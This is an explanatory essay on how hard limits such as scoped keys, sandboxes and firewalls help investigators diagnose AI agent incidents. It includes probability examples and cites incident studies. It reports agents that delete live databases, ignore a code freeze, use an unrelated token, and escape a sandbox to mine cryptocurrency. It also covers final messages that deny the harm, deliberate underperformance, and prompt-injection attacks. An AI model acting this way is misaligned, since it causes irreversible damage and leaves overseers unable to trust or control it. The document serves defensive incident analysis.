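# Using capability restrictions to simplify diagnosing AI agent failures

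## What there is to explain when an AI agent fails

An AI agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it take actions through tools, such as a browser, a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands) or a database interface. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, manage servers and send payments, and sometimes an agent deletes or sends something it shouldn't have. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm, or could plausibly have done so. Somebody then has to work out why it happened, and usually several explanations fit. People restrict an agent's capabilities mainly to prevent harm, but the restrictions also make incidents easier to diagnose. For example, if an agent had no way to reach the payment system, investigators can rule out any explanation in which it sent a payment.

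An online shop might use a support agent that reads customers' messages and can change the delivery address on an order. One morning, a customer complains that a parcel went to a street they have never heard of. The order database shows that the address changed overnight, but neither the customer nor anyone at the shop asked for the change.

### The parts of an agent

The model, which takes in text and produces text, is only one part of what the shop runs. The surrounding program, which developers often call scaffolding, assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier lookups. It then reads the model's reply and carries out any tool call in it. The shop's agent has one tool for looking up orders and another for changing addresses. To use them, it presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that a system uses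 to identify who is acting. The agent also has a memory, made up of notes from past conversations that the program feeds back to the model. The shop runs a second agent to handle returns.

Most of these parts leave records, though not always the ones an investigator wants. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They had it perform a series of actions and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. The richest source they found was the transcript, which records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results of one agent run. But OpenClaw does not store the exact text that the program assembled for the model at each step, or explicitly log which capabilities were available at the time. Gruber and Hilgert suggest recovering as much as possible about the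 available tools and permissions, because that narrows what could have happened.

### Capabilities and limits

"Capability" often refers to what a model knows or how well it reasons. For diagnosis the useful sense is wider: what the whole system can do. A model that writes excellent database queries cannot run one if the program gives it no tool for the purpose, and a mediocre model with the owner's password can do a great deal of damage. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, have some evidence that the surroundings matter more than the model. They rebuilt publicly reported agent incidents offline and ran agents on five current models through them. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the models explained 2%. (All five were recent models. Some weaker ones repeated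 mistakes that none of the five made, so a wider selection would probably raise the second figure.)

A permission is an action the agent is directly allowed to take. The agent's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs and people. The shop's agent has permission to edit an address field, which gives it the authority to make the warehouse send a customer's order to a stranger.

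A hard limit is a restriction that something outside the model enforces, so it holds whatever the model decides. The enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks an action, such as a firewall or an access check. A soft limit, such as an instruction or a trained refusal, depends on the model complying. If the shop tells its agent to change an address only when the account holder asks, it has set a soft limit, whereas a database that rejects every address change to a shipped order enforces a hard one.

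In July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, although its user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. The freeze was a soft limit, and the agent held credentials for the database, so no hard limit prevented the deletion.

Soft limits sometimes work, which is partly why they are awkward for an investigator. To know what a soft limit excluded, the investigator has to know how that particular model would have behaved, and that is usually what is in dispute. When Wang and colleagues defended their rebuilt incidents with instructions or warning labels, harm occurred in 0% to 28% of sessions, depending on the model. With checks at the tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, it stayed between 2% and 5% for all five models. But even these hard limits were far from reliable, and harm rose to between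 10% and 43% against variants that the researchers wrote to get round them.

### Five explanations for one changed address

The shop's investigator can think of five ways in which the address might have changed:

- The model misread a request. Another customer asked about a different order, and the model applied the new address to this one.
- A message contained a prompt injection, which is text that a third party places in an agent's input to make the agent follow that party's instructions.
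- Another agent used the same credential. The returns agent logs in to the order database with the support agent's key, so the database records both under one name.
- Memory from an earlier session was stale. A note from the spring says that the customer is about to move, and the move fell through.
- An outsider used a stolen key and changed the address without going through any agent.

Bad instructions to the agent, a stolen key and a stale note would each leave much the same row in the order database, but each needs a different repair. Replacing the key, for example, would not fix the instructions or update the note.

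It is not unusual for a failure to have five plausible explanations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary financial adviser agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The paper lists five plausible causes: poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the agent's document store, a prompt injection, a model update and a weakness in the check on the transaction tool. It then compares what three investigators could examine. The company that built the model can examine its weights and training data. The firm that deployed the agent has logs, prompts and tool calls, but cannot look inside the model. A regulator sees only inputs and outputs and has to infer the rest, with much less confidence. The shop is in the deploying firm's position, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun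 consider the most common.

A real case from spring 2026 resembles the shop's. Outsiders took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, had built for people locked out of their accounts. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the chatbot "happily obliged" when hackers asked it for access. Days later, Meta filed a breach notice that put the number of people affected at 20,225 or more, as *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported. Meta said that the tool had worked as intended and that, because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system never checked whether the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Meta promised to fix that check.

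Meta has a stake in how the failure is explained, and both accounts can be true, since the chatbot did pass on the request and nothing behind it stopped the reset. But they imply different fixes, because training the chatbot to reject suspicious requests more often would not have added the missing check.

### Three families of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents the most developed agent-specific scheme for sorting explanations of failures. The scheme borrows from the study of human error in fields like aviation and groups explanations into three families.

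System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data, its learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. In May 2025 somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. To test for such a cause, an investigator needs the system prompt in force at the time and a log of recent changes.

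Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information that reaches the agent in a particular deployment. Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history, but gives generic advice whenever the order service temporarily stops accepting requests. The model and its instructions are the same in both cases. The evidence is in the tool's error messages and what it returned.

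Cognitive errors are failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook an existing component and plan a duplicate. To diagnose such an error, the investigator wants to compare the model's inputs with its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. Ezell and colleagues use the label to describe flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the model has a human-like mind.

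They also match each kind of record to the families it bears on. Customer messages and tool errors bear only on contextual factors, and change logs only on system factors. No kind of record bears on cognitive errors alone. The chain of thought and the record of actions bear on all three families, and the chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. So concluding that "the model got it wrong" depends heavily on first ruling out the other possibilities.

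The families can also overlap. A prompt injection succeeds because somebody planted the text, the scaffolding failed to filter it, and the model followed it. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. The public record doesn't show whether the model failed to tell the hidden commands from a real user's requests, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Finding out would require the logs and reasoning text, which the public advisories left out.

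In the shop's case, the misread request is a cognitive error, while the prompt injection and the stale memory are contextual. The other two candidates, that the returns agent or a thief made the change, have no obvious place in the scheme because the support agent would not have acted. Ezell and colleagues do not claim that their list is exhaustive, but it applies to an agent that did something, so the shop's investigator first has to establish that the support agent made the change.

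### Why ordinary debugging falls short

A conventional program changes delivery addresses at a few known places in its code, and a programmer can read that code to see what triggers the change. An agent with a general-purpose tool such as a shell can make the same change in ways that nobody wrote down. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file.

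They could not eliminate this variation, even after fixing everything under their control. Models choose their words partly at random, the text that the program assembles differs slightly from run to run, and outside services return different responses at different times. One repeat without a failure therefore proves little. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit deletion, current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions, so an investigator who tried it once would have had a roughly even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

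Outsiders can also make an agent fail. A support agent has to read what the public sends it, and a language model receives both instructions and data as text. Prompt injection and related attacks account for 82 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified by root cause, more than any other group. Most of those 82 were demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in the real world, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Far more often, the agent was doing its task and hit an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. These counts cover only public reports, so they may miss successful attacks that nobody noticed. Even so, an investigator who knows the field mainly through security research will probably suspect injection too readily.

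It is harder to tell who did what when several agents are running at once. OpenClaw can start subagents for parts of a job, and in a subagent's transcript the parent's instructions are labeled "user", as if a person had typed them. The investigator has to trace session identifiers to discover that no person was involved. The shop's two agents share one key, so the database has no such identifiers to tell them apart.

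Asking the agent what went wrong is not much help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and the final message from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

### How far AI incident analysis has come

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) surveyed how AI incidents are defined, monitored, reported and analysed, and concluded that analysis "remains nascent". The basic terms are unsettled. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts near misses as incidents, while the European Union's AI Act applies its reporting duties to serious harm that has already happened. The database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Other safety-critical industries systematically collect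 reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Detection is patchy too. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. The European Commission's reporting template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause. The definitive root cause, which someone still has to find, is left to a final report. That seems reasonable for a form due within days.

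Methods for finding the cause of a failure are starting to appear. Wang and colleagues treat each published incident report as a claim about a cause, and test it by running agents on both a reconstruction of the incident and a copy that lacks only the blamed cause. They reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 attempts, though some reproductions required older or weaker models or adjustments to the reconstruction. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) reports that existing log-based methods can lead investigators of a single incident to the faulty agent, the faulty step or the tool call, but not to the place in the program's source code where an attack got in.

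Much of the difficulty in explaining agent failures comes from inaccurate or incomplete incident reports. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and 2 more conflicted with their sources. One of those 2 was a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. Of the 12 reconstructions that never reproduced the harm, 7 involved destructive commands or cloud operations where the report described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Reports seldom give the model's version, its system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step.

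## How a hard limit rules out a cause in advance

The shop's investigator has five explanations for the changed address and would rather not chase all of them. Suppose the shop had set three hard limits before the incident:

- The returns agent had its own key, and the database refused any address change made with it.
- The program deleted the support agent's notes at the end of every conversation.
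- The database accepted the support agent's key only from the shop's own server.

The investigator could then set aside the shared credential, the stale memory and the stolen key almost at once. For the stolen key, the reasoning runs like this:

1. To change the address, an outsider with a stolen key needed to be able to log in from somewhere other than the shop's server.
2. The limit removed that ability.
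3. The limit held that night.
4. So an outsider with a stolen key did not change the address.

None of the premises is certain, so "ruling out" a cause only means treating it as too improbable to pursue. The third premise needs evidence from the night of the failure, because an engineer might have switched the rule off for maintenance and forgotten to switch it back on.

The second premise is probably the one most often false. People check that a limit blocks the obvious route to an action and assume there is no other. In April 2026, the software company PocketOS lost its live database to a coding agent doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to founder Jer Crane's account in eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the database and its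 backups. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. An investigator who inferred from the agent's staging permissions that it could not touch live data would have wrongly ruled it out as the cause.

Describing the ability more narrowly doesn't help. If the investigator says that deleting the live database requires the database's own password, and that the agent never had it, the second premise is true but the first is false, because the token was enough to delete the database without the password.

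### Putting numbers on the argument

Since limits sometimes fail, it helps to work with probabilities. Let w_i be the share of incidents that cause i would produce if there were no limits. Let e_i be the probability that a limit fails to stop cause i when it arises, with e_i = 1 where there is no limit. After an incident, the probability that cause i was responsible is

w_i·e_i / (w_1·e_1 + w_2·e_2 + … + w_n·e_n)

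This is Bayes' theorem applied to the fact that an incident got through, and counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that of 2,000 wrong address changes at shops with no limits, 600 come from misread requests, 500 from prompt injections, 400 from the shared credential, 200 from stale memory and 300 from stolen keys. (These proportions are invented. A real shop would have to estimate them from past incidents or judgement.) If the shops add the three limits and each limit fails 1% of the time, all 600 misreadings and 500 injections still happen, but only 4 changes through the shared credential get past the limits, along with 2 from stale memory and 3 from stolen keys. The limited causes now account for 9 of the 1,109 remaining incidents, so their joint share has fallen from 45% to about 0.8%.

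| Cause | No limits | Three limits, each failing 1% of the time | Three limits, each failing 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | 30% | 54.1% | 46.9% |
| Prompt injection | 25% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Shared credential | 20% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Stale memory | 10% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Stolen key | 15% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Uncertainty | 2.23 bits | 1.07 bits | 1.66 bits |

A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Four equally likely causes carry two bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. When the shares are unequal, the uncertainty is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all the causes, where p is each cause's share. The shop's investigator starts with slightly more than two bits of uncertainty, and the limits reduce it to little more than one bit, about the same as a coin toss between a misreading and an injection.

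A split of 54% to 45% is too close to justify blaming the model, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence cannot separate plausible causes. But the limits have narrowed the investigator's job to reading the customers' messages from that night for planted instructions. The stolen key may still deserve a few minutes despite its 0.3%, because a thief could use it again and replacing it is easy.

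The result depends heavily on how often the limits fail. If each fails 20% of the time, there is still about a 14% chance that the cause is the shared credential, the stale memory or the stolen key, so an investigator who ignored them would be wrong in about one case in seven. A 20% failure rate is plausible, given how often harm got past the tool-level checks in Wang and colleagues' tests when the researchers tried to get around them. For causes that involve an attacker, such as a stolen key, e_i should reflect how often the limit fails against someone trying to defeat it, which may be much more often than in everyday use.

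The probability e_i should also cover mistakes about the limit itself. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating the risk of rare disasters, points out that the probability a risk assessment gives for a hazard holds only if the assessment's main argument is correct. Suppose the shop's engineers calculate that an outside login gets past a correctly written firewall rule once in 100,000 attempts. If there is a 2% chance that they wrote the rule wrongly and it blocks nothing, then e_i is about 2%, and the once-in-100,000 figure barely affects it.

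### Why limits help only by contrast

Some limits make incidents rarer without making them easier to explain. Suppose the shop replaces its three limits with a single check, so that the database changes an address only after the account holder enters a code sent to their phone. The check blocks all five causes, since an account holder who never asked for a change has no reason to enter the code. If it fails 1% of the time, whichever cause is behind the request, wrong address changes become a hundred times rarer. But every product w_i·e_i shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out of the formula, so the shares are still 30%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 15%. When an incident does occur, the investigator is back to 2.23 bits of uncertainty about its cause.

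The shop should still want the check, because preventing 99 incidents in 100 matters more than explaining the last one quickly. But it shouldn't expect the check to help with diagnosis. Limits narrow the list of likely causes when they reduce the probability of some causes much more than others.

A limit can make the remaining incidents harder to explain. For example, suppose misreadings cause 90% of a shop's wrong address changes, while injections and stolen keys cause 5% each. An investigator who guesses "misreading" will usually be right, and the uncertainty about the cause is only about 0.57 bits. A limit that stops 99% of the misreadings would prevent 89% of the incidents. Most of the rest would be injections and stolen keys, in equal numbers, and the uncertainty would rise to about 1.33 bits.

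Contrast is possible even when every cause is limited. Suppose each limit in the original shop fails 1% of the time, except the filter against prompt injections, which fails 20% of the time. Incidents fall by 94%, and injections cause about 87% of those that remain. The investigator then knows to start with injections, as long as the shop knows roughly how weak its filter is. If the engineers believe the filter is as good as the other limits, they will estimate that injections cause only 25% of the remaining incidents.

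A restriction is most useful for diagnosis when it helps separate causes that otherwise look alike, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the central difficulty of attribution. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment in the model. Suppose only the company's own staff could write to the shared memory in such a system. Poisoning by an outsider would then be unlikely, and an investigator would have more reason to suspect the model. A limit on the agent's spending would not help separate these two causes, however strictly the company enforced it.

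### Incidents that should have been impossible

Sometimes an incident occurs that the limits should have prevented outright. At the shop with the phone codes, any address change that the account holder did not confirm is such an incident. The investigator still doesn't know who or what asked for the change, but knows straight away that something is wrong with the check. There are only a few places to look:

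- the part of the database that compares the code a customer enters with the code the shop sent
- the service that sends the codes, which may have used a wrong phone number
- any route into the database that bypasses the check, such as an administrator's console

Without the check, the investigator would have had no such list, because any part of the system might have behaved as designed.

An incident that contradicts a narrower limit gives the investigator more information. Suppose the order database's log shows that the returns agent's key changed the address, although the database should refuse address changes made with that key. Either the access rule was missing or faulty, or the log entry is wrong. If the rule was at fault, the investigator knows which enforcement point to repair and which key made the change. Accident investigators in other industries often draw such possibilities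 as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an event.

The log belongs on the list because logging tools fail too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming an agent, since a broken dependency or a mismatched permission can make a correct action look defective. If the enforcement points log only "blocked" or "allowed", a safety team cannot compare failures between those points, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes, because the log doesn't show why the system let an input influence the decision.

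Finding the failed limit is sometimes enough for a repair, but it doesn't settle the original question. If the phone check failed because of a software bug, fixing the bug protects the next customer. But the shop still doesn't know whether an attacker is sending its agent malicious messages, and if one is, they may find the next gap.

### Causes that nobody listed

The formula divides the probability among the causes on the investigator's list. If the true cause isn't on the list, ruling out some of the listed causes only makes the investigator more confident in the wrong ones that remain.

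*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an AI model built to work as an agent. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the violations as a conventional security incident, such as misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But they kept recurring, with no clear pattern in time. When the team matched the firewall's timestamps to the training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address and used the team's processors for mining, although no task called for either. Because the agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox,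 an isolated computing environment, anyone who trusted what the paper calls "the assumed execution boundary" had a reason to rule out the agent as the cause.

Philosophers of science call this general difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives. Kyle Stanford, who developed it in a 2006 book, studied episodes in which scientists eliminated every rival they could think of and accepted the theory that remained. Other scientists later preferred theories that the first group had never considered. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts the problem in terms of probability. It adds a catch-all to the listed hypotheses, which is the hypothesis that all of them are false. When evidence counts against a listed hypothesis, the probability it loses goes to those that remain, including the catch-all. If w is the initial probability of the best explanation and c that of the catch-all,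 then eliminating every other rival can raise the best explanation's probability to at most w / (w + c). If the two start out equally probable, that maximum is one half.

For the shop, suppose that causes nobody thought of account for 5% of wrong address changes, and scale the five listed causes down to 95%. With the three limits in place, each failing 1% of the time, the unlisted causes rise to nearly 9%, because no limit targets them, though one might block some by chance. They are then more than ten times as probable as the shared credential, the stale memory and the stolen key combined. If the investigator then reads every message from that night and finds no injection, the probability of a misreading can reach 85% at most. So as limits and evidence eliminate the listed causes, it matters more that the list is complete.

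Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives may not apply to an agent deployment as it does to fundamental physics. He exempts cases where somebody has clearly divided up all the possibilities, and hard limits can make such a division possible. If the order database accepts changes only from accounts with a key, and four accounts have one, then one of those four made the change. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* disputes the exemption on two grounds. First, the scientists in Stanford's own cases often believed that they had covered every possibility, so that belief is weak evidence that a division is complete. Second, a division can be complete yet too vague to test. "The support agent made the change, or something else did" must be true, but "something else" gives an investigator nothing specific to look for.

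In the shop's case, the reply seems mostly right about who made the change and mostly wrong about why. Each of the four accounts is specific enough to check, and an engineer can verify that there is no fifth, whereas nobody can verify that a list of possible theories in physics is complete. This still assumes that the database has no flaw that lets somebody write to it without a key. And if the support agent's account made the change, there is no complete list of reasons why a model might write the wrong address. For the same reason, it is sensible to let investigators add factors that are missing from the standard categories in incident reports, as Ezell and colleagues suggest.

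Safety engineers have a method for keeping track of such doubts. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has some property such as being safe. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed building confidence in such an argument by listing the reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one at a time. They call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three types, which fit the argument about the stolen key well:

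- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a record of a login from an unknown address that night.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The investigator may have read today's firewall settings, which somebody corrected after the incident.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing but breaks the step to the conclusion. The firewall may have blocked every outside address while the thief was working from the shop's own server.

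Goodenough and colleagues' own example is a medical device whose keypad markings are supposed to be unambiguous. They identify six doubts, eliminate four, and write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six". The two remaining doubts are whether the people who tested the keypad were typical and whether the test conditions were typical. Goodenough and colleagues stress that 4|6 is not a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. A trivial doubt counts as much as a serious one, so the count is useful for showing which doubts are still open but cannot replace an estimate of e_i.

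The method also deals with the incomplete list by recording that it may be incomplete. In the keypad case, one step of the argument is that the keypad will not cause entry errors if designers have dealt with all the identified design errors. The method attaches a doubt to this step, which is that they may not have identified all the relevant errors. Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can always raise further doubts, and that in practice engineers stop when no further doubt seems credible. Recording the doubts shows a reviewer where the investigator stopped, and the reviewer may know of a cause the investigator missed, though this doesn't solve Stanford's problem.

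### Limits that fail together

A team worried about a limit's 1% failure rate might add a second limit on the same cause, also with a 1% failure rate, and multiply the rates to estimate that both will fail together one time in 10,000. The multiplication is valid only if the limits fail independently. Suppose half of each limit's failures come from a single event, such as a faulty update that switches both off. Then both fail together about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as the multiplication implies. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the second limit adds no protection, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes about layers of AI safety techniques.

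Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that approve or block an agent's actions fail together. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that should have been blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. A plausible reason for the overlap between the judges is that the same actions are difficult for both, though Yang could not determine how much of it this explains. The experiment had no attacker adapting to the checks, and Yang does not consider independence established even between the rules and the judges. Independence is also not enough when the rules don't cover the task. On a set of cloud-computing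 tasks outside their coverage, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions.

The nuclear industry has worked on the same problem, which engineers call common-cause failure, for decades because reactors depend on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) defines it as the failure or degradation of two or more components, close together in time, through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. The coupling mechanism is whatever exposes several components to the same cause, such as a common design, maintenance schedule or environment. For an agent's limits, it could be a script that configures all of them or an administrator account that can switch them all off.

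Once an investigator finds that one limit failed, the others become more suspect. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) gives the example of a valve that failed because poor control of procedures had left a switch wrongly set. Checking the same switch on the twin valve doesn't rule out a fault in the twin, because the same poor procedures might have caused a different one, such as badly installed packing. The NRC also gives no credit for a later test that the twin passes. That rule is stricter than an investigator needs, since the NRC is estimating what could have happened and the investigator wants to know what did happen. Even so, passing a test the next morning is only weak evidence that a limit was working the night before.

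Coupling between the limits changes what the shop's investigator should conclude from finding one of them off. Suppose the rule restricting the support agent's key to the shop's own server was off that night. If the three limits fail independently, the probability that the stolen key was the cause goes back up to about 21%, while the shared credential and the stale memory stay below 1% combined. If one configuration script sets all three limits and that script had failed, the combined probability of the three causes returns to 45%, where it was before the shop set any limits.

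## What makes a limit strong enough to rely on

How far an investigator can trust a limit depends on how often it fails. A small organisation has too few incidents to measure that, but it can examine how the limit works. Security engineers have had a standard for this since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force worried that a legitimate user might write a program to access files above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is authorised to do.

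### Three conditions for a check

Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

- The system must always invoke it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Each requirement supports part of the argument that ruled out the stolen key as the cause. That argument depended on the firewall rule preventing an outsider from logging in from elsewhere, which it does only if every login goes through it. If the database also accepts logins over a backup connection that bypasses the firewall, a thief could have logged in that way while the rule worked correctly.

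The argument also assumed that the rule was in force that night, which tampering could make false. If the support agent had a shell on the machine that runs the firewall, with enough rights to edit the firewall's settings, the rule can't help clear the agent, because the agent could have switched it off and on again.

The size requirement gives people a reason to believe that the check meets the other two requirements. It also reduces the risk of mistakes in the rule, because someone can read a short rule in full.

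Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Anderson also considered the operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large to verify, so it could not itself serve as the reference monitor. Several teams had also broken into it.

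Anderson didn't accept failed break-ins as a substitute for verification. If a team of testers attacks a system and fails to break in, Anderson concludes only that "the security state of the system is unknown". This is a little too strict, since a good team's failure is some evidence that the system is secure, but that evidence doesn't cover routes the team never tried.

A reference monitor also depends on things outside it, including working hardware and reliable identification of who is making a request. At the shop, the support agent and the returns agent originally shared a key, so even a perfect check in the database could not have applied different rules to them.

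### Ranking the limits

The table ranks common limits from weakest to strongest by how well they meet Anderson's requirements.

| Limit | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | No, the model may ignore it | No, other text in the input can override it | The text is short, but its effect is hard to predict |
| Trained refusal | No, the model has to recognise the request | Partly, since users can reword a request to get round it | No, it is spread across the model's weights |
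| Check inside the agent's own program | Only for actions that the program handles | Only if the agent cannot edit the program | Often |
| Operating-system sandbox | Yes, for every process the agent starts inside it | Yes, apart from flaws in the operating system | No |
| Network control | Yes, for traffic that crosses it | Yes, if the agent cannot administer it | The rules often are, the equipment's software isn't |
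| Scoped credential (a key valid only for certain actions) | Yes, for requests made with that credential | Yes, if the agent cannot change its scope | Depends on the service that checks it |
| Separate machine | Yes, except over connections left open | Yes, if the machines share no administrator account | Often, if there are few connections |

This ranking is based on how the limits work, not on measured failure rates, and a careless configuration can reverse it. Moving from trained refusals to checks in the program matters most because it replaces a soft limit with a hard one.

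A check inside the agent's program is easy to bypass by accident. Suppose the program blocks any command that deletes files, but the agent writes and runs a script to tidy up a folder, and the script deletes files. The program checked only the command to run the script, not what the script did. An operating-system sandbox set to forbid deletion would have blocked this, because the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the deletion itself, whichever program attempts it.

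But the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and Anderson thought even a few hundred thousand instructions were too many. On one day in December 2025, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025) counted 160 new kernel CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. Most such flaws probably don't let a program escape a sandbox, but nobody can read the whole kernel to make sure.

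The last four limits are ranked more loosely because they restrict different things. A firewall doesn't affect what an agent does to files on its own machine. A scoped credential restricts the agent wherever it runs, unless the agent finds a broader one, as the agent at PocketOS did. Separate machines come last because they share the least. But a support agent needs some connections to do its job, so an investigator still has to find out what crosses them.

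Several limits can also depend on one component, so they can fail together. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on building secure systems from parts that don't trust each other, calls the platform that enforces the rules a "central point of failure" for every program running on it. In a typical company, the platform includes the kernel, the administrator accounts and the administrators. Two sandboxes on the same kernel therefore give less protection than two separate machines.

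### Limits on what a model knows

Developers also try to limit a model's knowledge. They may filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has.

Investigators may be too quick to use these limits to rule out causes as well. Suppose somebody changed the delivery address by exploiting an obscure flaw in the database software, and the developer of the shop's model had filtered material on such flaws out of its training data. The investigator would still need to establish whether this filtering rules out the support agent.

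Filtering a database flaw out of an agent's training data probably isn't a strong enough limit to rely on. No component checks each use of the knowledge, so there is no enforcement point to inspect. The filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have worked out how to exploit the flaw from general knowledge of databases. If the agent can browse the web, it can look the flaw up, and anyone who writes to the agent can describe it in a message. Unlearning is usually weaker still, because it may only suppress the knowledge, and a little further training can sometimes bring it back.

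Limits on knowledge help an investigator because nobody can switch them off temporarily for maintenance. If the agent was running the same model weights that the developer tested, whatever the filtering achieved was still in place when the failure occurred.

The usual evidence that a model lacks an ability is that testers tried to elicit it and failed. But testers can also fail when the model has the ability. They may have worded the task badly, given the model too few attempts or left out a tool that the agent had during the incident. The model may also have underperformed on purpose.

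Suppose the investigator thinks the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and that the tests would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were there. If the tests don't find it, the probability that the model has it falls from 50% to about 29%, which is far too high to rule the ability out. Testers can do better by training copies of the model to have the ability and hide it, then checking how often the same tests find it. If the tests find it in 95% of these copies, and the copies resemble the real case, then finding nothing in the original leaves about a 5% probability that it has the ability. In most deployments, it is easier to restrict what the agent can reach than to establish that its model lacks an ability.

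### When a permitted program does the work

Even a check that meets all of Anderson's requirements determines only whether the program making a request has permission. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

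The user couldn't have written to that file directly. An investigator who looked up the user's permissions would have ruled the user out, and one who looked for recent changes to the debugging code would have found none. That code had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its new permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the user and the company, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a file.

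In the terms of Miller's dissertation, the user had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to change it through the compiler. That authority depended on the compiler's behavior as well as the permissions, so a list of permissions alone isn't enough to tell whether the user could change the file.

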